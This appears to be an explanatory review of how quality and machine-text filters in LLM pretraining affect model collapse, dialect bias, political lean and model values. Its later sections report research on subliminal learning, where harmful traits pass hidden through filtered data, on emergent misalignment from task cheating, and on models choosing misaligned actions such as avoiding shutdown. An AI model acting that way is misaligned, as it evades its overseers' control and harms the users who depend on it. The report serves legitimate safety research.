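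The evidence that the method slows collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves on human data, but the test was very different from a real pipeline. The researchers fine-tuned small models instead of pretraining them from scratch. All the text came from Wikipedia articles or continued them. This uniform source and style probably made machine text easier to find than it would be on the open web.

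Keeping old data may also be enough to prevent much of the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), cited by Drayson and colleagues, greatly reduced collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each new round of synthetic text to it. When Drayson and colleagues mixed in text from earlier rounds, it made little difference, but they point out that they held the dataset's size fixed, whereas the earlier study let it grow. A developer who adds new crawls to an archive of old ones is closer to the growing dataset, while one who trains mainly on the latest snapshot is closer to the fixed one, although that snapshot also contains many old pages.

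### Deliberate rewriting

Synthetic training data is machine-written, so its effects help show whether machine-written text is harmful in itself. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, found that the harm depends on how a model produced the text. The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models, using over 100,000 GPU-hours. According to the later Hugging Face post, training was 5 to 10 times as fast on a mixture of roughly one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text.

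*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* also compared rephrasing existing text with generating new textbook-style text. It reports no degradation from rephrased text at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The experiments covered a single round of training on synthetic text. Larger generators did not necessarily produce better data than models with about 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on copying a much stronger model.

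A likely reason for the difference is that a rephrased page keeps the information from its human-written source. When a model writes a textbook from a short prompt, everything in it comes from the model, and many such textbooks may cover the same topics in the same way.

Machine-written web pages include both kinds. A marketing site that generates 500 articles from a list of keywords resembles the textbook case, while an engineer who has a chatbot tidy up repair notes is closer to rephrasing. A detector trained to recognise AI editing may flag both, even though the engineer's page contains new information and the keyword articles may contain none. The gains from rephrasing are therefore a reason not to remove every page that an AI has written or edited. They don't show that typical machine-written web pages are useful, because no developer chose the sources for those pages or checked the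 results.

Microsoft's objection to imitation doesn't apply equally to all synthetic data either. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn how documents in the pretraining corpus relate to one another, use it to write a large new corpus, and then train on both corpora together. The synthetic text comes from the developer's own data, so this method doesn't require an outside teacher model.

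### Whether any filter helps with enough compute

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question the case for filtering of any kind. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples of Common Crawl from before 2023. They kept increasing model size and training length and compared the best result they could get from each dataset, whereas most studies give each dataset the same limited amount of training. They measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of LLM-written texts.

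The smallest sample had about 670 million tokens:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually did better than all five filtered versions. With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking most of them.

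Much of this happens because the filtered text runs out. A training run of 10 billion tokens repeats the DCLM version about 700 times but the unfiltered sample only 15 times. The filtered text may be better per token, but a large model soon has nothing left to learn from it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images and captions. Keeping the top 10–20% of the data worked best with little training, and keeping 40% worked best with 20 times as much training.

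Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose. In one test, they shuffled the words on extra web pages and added up to eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Small models got worse. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except with the largest amount, where it had not yet caught up. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. Random strings of letters, which contain no information, did little damage to large models.

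The researchers' explanation is that a large enough model can recognise junk and process it separately from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, assuming that inputs from different sources never overlap. In their data, the shuffled pages gave no advantage at the first token of a document, which fits this explanation because the model can't yet detect whether the words are in order.

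This explanation fits machine-written text poorly. Detectors can often recognise such text from a few hundred words, so a large model could probably learn to distinguish it too, and predict human prose accurately given enough preceding text. But the opening of a page usually gives little indication of whether a person or a machine wrote it. From a neutral opening, a model might continue in a chatbot's style about as often as its training pages did. The tests by Mohri and colleagues would barely detect this, because they average the prediction error over whole documents and one of the three test sets is machine-written.

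Mohri and colleagues expect real harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. To estimate how common such text is, they had an LLM compare web pages with exam answers in four subjects. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The pages all date from before chatbots were common, so the check doesn't measure invented facts in AI-written articles. Dolezal and colleagues did not find significant evidence that factual errors rose as AI-written text spread, which is mildly reassuring. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether AI-written text would be detrimental.

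The compute their result requires is also far out of reach. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the RefinedWeb rules, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over one of 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would win at about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less. By the usual approximation,

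compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

four passes over the whole crawl at 10³⁰ operations would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the size of the sample, and it compares the crawl only with the RefinedWeb rules, not with the stricter DCLM pipeline.

Running out of data is an even weaker reason to drop a machine-text filter than to relax a quality filter. A machine-text filter that removes a quarter of the pages leaves three-quarters of the text, whereas the quality filters in these tests left 2% or 13%.

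### Dates

A developer who doubts the detectors can use a page's age instead. If a page's exact text appears in a crawl from 2021, ChatGPT can't have written it. The crawl date is better evidence than a date printed on the page, because most pages don't have one and a site owner can change it.

A strict cut-off at the end of 2022 would remove almost all machine-written text, along with everything people have written since. The Pew team's detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. If that is about right, 65% of the pages such a rule removes would be human-written. By comparison, about 11% of the pages Open Pangram removes would be human-written, given its measured error rates on English-only pages. A date rule treats dialects and learners' English the same as any other writing from the same year, but it leaves recent events and recent language out of the training data.

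A pipeline gives up much less if it uses dates only to exempt old pages from the detector, but it must then record when each text was first collected, which many pipelines are not built to do. Microsoft, for example, keeps only the latest version of the page at each address in Common Crawl. If a travel site replaced its human-written guides with AI-written ones in 2024, that rule would keep the replacements and discard the originals. A developer worried about machine-written text could keep the older version whenever the newer one looks AI-written.

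Older crawls can still be poor training data. Hugging Face once deduplicated all its crawls together, starting with the newest, so the oldest lost any page that also appeared later. In a crawl from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse for training than the 90% that was removed, and contained more adverts and keyword lists. Pages that lasted long enough to be crawled again tended to be better. A developer who wants old human writing should therefore choose which copy to keep before deduplicating.

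### Websites and signed records

Judging a whole site, as Microsoft does, gives a detector more evidence than judging a single page. Suppose the detector flags 4.5% of human-written pages and 72% of machine-written ones, and the developer checks 50 pages from each site. An entirely human-written site would have about two flagged pages, and an entirely machine-written one about 36. If the detector's errors were independent, classifying these sites with a cut-off of 15 flagged pages would almost never produce a mistake.

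A detector's errors on pages from the same site are not independent. Templates can trigger Open Pangram across a whole site, and a forum for people learning English might get high scores on most of its pages. Filtering by site would then remove everything the community wrote, even if the detector's overall error rate is moderate. Inspecting sites by hand, as Microsoft does, should catch some of these cases, provided that staff don't mistake the same kinds of human writing for machine text. Small sites also have too few pages for a reliable count, and platforms that host many authors mix human and machine text under one address.

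PulseAugur's *LLM-generated content is rapidly growing on the web, study finds* summarises work on DeGenTWeb, a system that looks for websites dominated by LLM text with little human oversight. The researchers found that these sites were common in both Common Crawl and Bing search results. Detectors did worse than advertised when set to rarely flag human text as machine-written, so judging text by site still requires a good detector.

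With a signed record of a text's origin, developers wouldn't have to guess from its style whether a machine wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues recommend cryptographic standards such as C2PA over detection after the fact, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Such a standard attaches a record of who or what made a file, with a signature that reveals later changes. It is harder to apply to text than to photographs, because copying and pasting a paragraph leaves the record behind. Signed records could help a developer trust some new pages, but a missing record wouldn't show that a machine wrote the text, since almost all existing human writing lacks one.

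### Weights

A developer can also reduce how often a doubtful page appears in training without deleting it. This is what Drayson and colleagues did. If q is the detector's score for a passage, from 0 for human to 1 for machine, then the chance of drawing that passage is

weight = (1 − q)ᵇ / (sum of (1 − q)ᵇ over all passages)

where b sets how strongly the score counts. They drew 1.5 times as many passages as they started with and allowed at most 10 copies of any one. For three invented pages, that means 4.5 draws on average:

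| Detector score | Copies at b = 1 | Copies at b = 2 | Copies with a cut-off at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 |

Weighting helps most in the middle of the range, where the detector is unsure. It does little for human writing that the detector confidently mistakes for machine text, because a page that scores 0.95 still gets almost no weight. It can also reduce the influence of human pages that a cut-off would keep in full. If learners' pages typically score 0.5 and native speakers' pages 0.1, a cut-off at 0.9 keeps both in full, while weighting with b = 1 gives the learners' pages only 56% of the weight of the native speakers' pages.

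The scores must also be accurate as probabilities. Only 29% of the texts used to train this detector were human-written, so it leaned towards calling text machine-written, and its best cut-off was 0.87 instead of 0.5. A developer would have to recalibrate the scores before using them as weights on a web crawl where three-quarters of the pages are human-written, and again as the share of machine-written pages changes.

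## How do the filters affect a model's values?

Researchers can measure a model's values by testing its judgements, opinions and dispositions, such as which political statements it agrees with or which action it picks in a dilemma. A filter could change these values by changing which human viewpoints stay in the corpus. It could also change how much text by earlier models stays, and with it any habits the new model learns from that text.

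Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes a quality filter or a machine-text filter and then measures the model's values. The link is therefore inferred from studies of whole corpora, finished models and other changes to training data.

### Corpus differences in model output

In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether a model's output reveals which corpus it was trained on. They trained a small classifier to distinguish pages from RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which all come from Common Crawl but went through different pipelines. It identified the correct corpus for 89.8% of new pages. They then took an existing base model for each corpus, prompted it with a single token and collected 8,192 texts. The classifier identified the correct corpus for 89.2% of these texts, compared with 33%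 expected from guessing.

Much of this difference may have nothing to do with values. DCLM's text-extraction software often puts blank lines between sentences, and a classifier could tell DCLM from any other single corpus at least 97% of the time. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a better pair for judging a quality filter, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a quality classifier kept. A classifier told these two apart 78.1% of the time, probably in part because FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of science and teaching material. That figure is for the pages themselves, not for text from models trained on them.

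In another test, models trained on known mixtures of sources wrote text resembling each source in roughly the same proportions as the training mixture. If the same holds for viewpoints, a filter that halves a viewpoint's share of the training data would roughly halve how often it appears in a base model's unprompted text. Mansour and Heckel report that classification still works after fine-tuning, but they measured format, vocabulary and content, not opinions.

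### Political content

To study opinions directly, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three existing models and had two LLMs label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*).

| Training data | Used for | Left- or right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|---|
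| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last stage of pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The comparison between Dolma 3 and the more heavily filtered Dolmino 3 is the closest thing here to a test of filtering. The share of political documents is about a fifth lower in Dolmino 3, but the balance between left and right is almost the same. The two corpora also draw on different mixtures of sources, so filtering may not explain these differences. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political leaning, although the strength of its stance varies on some issues, such as foreign and economic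 policy.

They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, and compared the answers with the stances of the training documents on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88. But the stances of the pretraining corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well. The result fits the idea that political views come from pretraining text, but it isn't strong evidence that models absorb the politics of their own corpora in particular, and it doesn't show that a different filter would change their views.

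Olmo 3's stances leaned the same way before and after post-training. The correlation between its stances and the training data rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.96, after it was trained on example conversations. Those conversations leaned further left than the pretraining data, so post-training may have taught the model the lean again as well as preserving it.

Older evidence suggests that a quality filter's choice of good examples could matter more. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found a range of political leanings among models and suggested that newer ones may be more liberal because they learned from web text, which tends to be more liberal than older books. A quality filter that uses books as its standard might push in the other direction, although a web page can resemble a book in style without sharing its politics.

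### Judgements of dialect speakers

Filters remove AAL text at a higher rate than mainstream English, and models also judge AAL speakers more harshly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five existing models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed each model a text in AAL or standard American English and asked about its writer, without mentioning race. In one part of the study, the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

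The models associated AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, they convicted AAL speakers 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the crime was murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAL cases and 22.8% of standard English cases. Tests on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts with added noise showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

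Post-training hid the prejudice without removing it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. They rated each model's adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit reference to African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in AAL, with no mention of race | −1.15 | −1.03 |

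Only the first change was statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues infer that the prejudice comes from pretraining data, which includes parodies of AAL. They argue that data filters and human feedback remove open racism but not covert racism. A blocklist would catch a slur but miss a parody that contains no listed word. If a quality filter then removes more real AAL than parody, the model could learn a worse stereotype from what remains. If the filter removes both, the model's association between AAL and the stereotype might weaken. No one seems to have tested either possibility.

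Keeping more AAL in the corpus could help a model understand AAL speakers without changing how it judges them. In the study, larger models predicted AAL text better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice.

Later tests show the same pattern in newer models and other dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives they predicted for a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten, including those with post-training, associated AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English drew more favourable adjectives than American English for tenants, but less favourable ones as the relationship became closer. An LLM wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so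 the test may partly measure responses to an LLM's imitation of the dialect.

The size of the bias also depends on how researchers ask. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets separately and then together, and the bias was larger when they rated them together. Some models also still show open prejudice. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of training with human feedback, every model tested gave unfavourable descriptions when the prompt named African Americans.

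Post-training can also pass on values from pretraining, because developers often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, which is usually built from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found a matching difference in the pretrained models, and it persisted in reward models they trained themselves, though enough preference data narrowed it. This shows that differences from pretraining can last, but it doesn't show that filters cause them, because Gemma and Llama differ in much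 more than their filters.

Reward models can also have a dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models often scored African American Language (AAL) text lower and steered conversations towards White Mainstream English. Restoring dialect text to the pretraining corpus would not remove this bias from the reward models.

### The tone of machine-written text

A filter could also affect values through machine-written pages. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were more alike than other sites and more positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.70 compared with 0.34. They worry that a web full of such text could crowd out dissent.

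Suppose these scores apply to a whole crawl in which 24% of pages are machine-written. The average sentiment would be 0.43. Removing every machine-written page would make the corpus less cheerful, lowering the average to 0.34. A quality filter that lets machine-written pages through at twice the rate of human ones would instead raise the average from 0.43 to 0.48.

The difference in tone may not come entirely from AI, because machine-written text is more common on commercial sites, and sales copy is cheerful even when people write it. Dolezal and colleagues did not train a model, so their study can't show whether a more positive corpus produces a more positive chatbot. Post-training also affects a chatbot's tone much more directly than pretraining data does.

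The evidence is better that models pick up each other's writing style. Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. Fine-tuning lowered a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart from 97.4% to 79.8%. But the training answers came directly from one model, whereas a web crawl mixes the output of many models with human writing.

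### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

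Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it behave badly in other ways. They then had it produce numbers or worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and filtered out wrong answers and signs of bad behaviour. Students trained on the numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, and students trained on the solutions did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students trained on solutions.

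Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Their theorem helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's output on some input changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

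Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails.

This condition matters for a web crawl because a new model normally starts pretraining from random weights, which it doesn't share with the chatbots that wrote pages in the crawl. The risk is greater when a developer continues training an existing model on new web text, because that model or a closely related one may have written some of it.

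Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the trait passes through accidental structures that unrelated models don't share. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer without a shared starting point. They fine-tuned small base models on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted the runs in which the student preferred that animal more than any control student did.

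| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower counts were far above chance, so a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text. Machine-written pages in a crawl come from many models with different traits, which should dilute the effect further.

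Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. Deleting mentions of a trait therefore can't guarantee that students won't acquire it, while a machine-text filter at least removes the whole page. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, which is closer to what a crawl contains. Neither they nor Cloud and colleagues post-trained the students afterwards, so it is unclear whether post-training would remove the acquired traits.

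### What the corpus says about AI

The best causal evidence that removing pretraining text can change a model's dispositions comes from filtering by topic. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained mainly on DCLM. One used the ordinary data. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had extra LLM-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team gave each model dilemmas with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

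| Pretraining data | Dilemmas that the added documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference either way. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. Because of the cost of training, the team trained each version only once and could not measure variation between runs.

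Post-training reduced the effect but did not erase it. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to correct later, which would weaken the case for simply removing examples of it.

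In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that standard post-training corrected this in chats but not in tasks where the model acts on its own. They eliminated the problem by training on documents that broke the link between cheating on a task and being a bad AI. Tice and colleagues did not find that their own documents prevented emergent misalignment, so the effect seems to depend on the documents' content.

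These experiments changed the corpus's subject matter but not the quality filter. They are relevant to machine-text filters because the documents that improved behaviour were machine-written. A page's content may affect a model's values more than whether a machine wrote it, so a detector that removed similar pages from a crawl could make the model's dispositions worse, while one that removed machine-written stories about dangerous AI might improve them.

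### What removal could gain and lose

Removing machine-written text might lead a new model to copy fewer of earlier models' habits, including habits no one can see in the text. It could also make human viewpoints a larger share of the corpus. But detectors make mistakes, and many people use AI to express their own views. Dolezal and colleagues note that AI can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part in public discussion. Filtering out the pages they edited with AI would also remove their opinions from the corpus.

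Which effect is larger depends on how often the detector misclassifies pages written by the people concerned. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-written, and a minority view appears on 10% of human pages and 2% of machine-written ones. The detector catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 3% of human pages that don't express the view.

| False positive rate for pages with the minority view | Share of the corpus that expresses it |
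|---|---|
| No filter | 8.1% |
| 3% | 9.3% |
| 17% | 8.1% |
| 28.5% | 7.1% |

If the filter's error rate is the same on pages that express the view as on everyone else's pages, the view becomes more prominent, even though the filter removes some of the pages that express it. If the error rate on those pages is above about 17%, the view becomes rarer than it was without a filter. Open Pangram's error rate on older pages that mix English with another language is 28.5%, well above that.

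An experiment could measure the filters' effect on values directly by training four models on the same number of tokens: one with neither filter, two with one filter each, and one with both. Giving all four the same post-training and then running the tests of dialect, politics and conduct described above would show which differences last through post-training. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 H100 hours, so four models of that size would take about 80,000.
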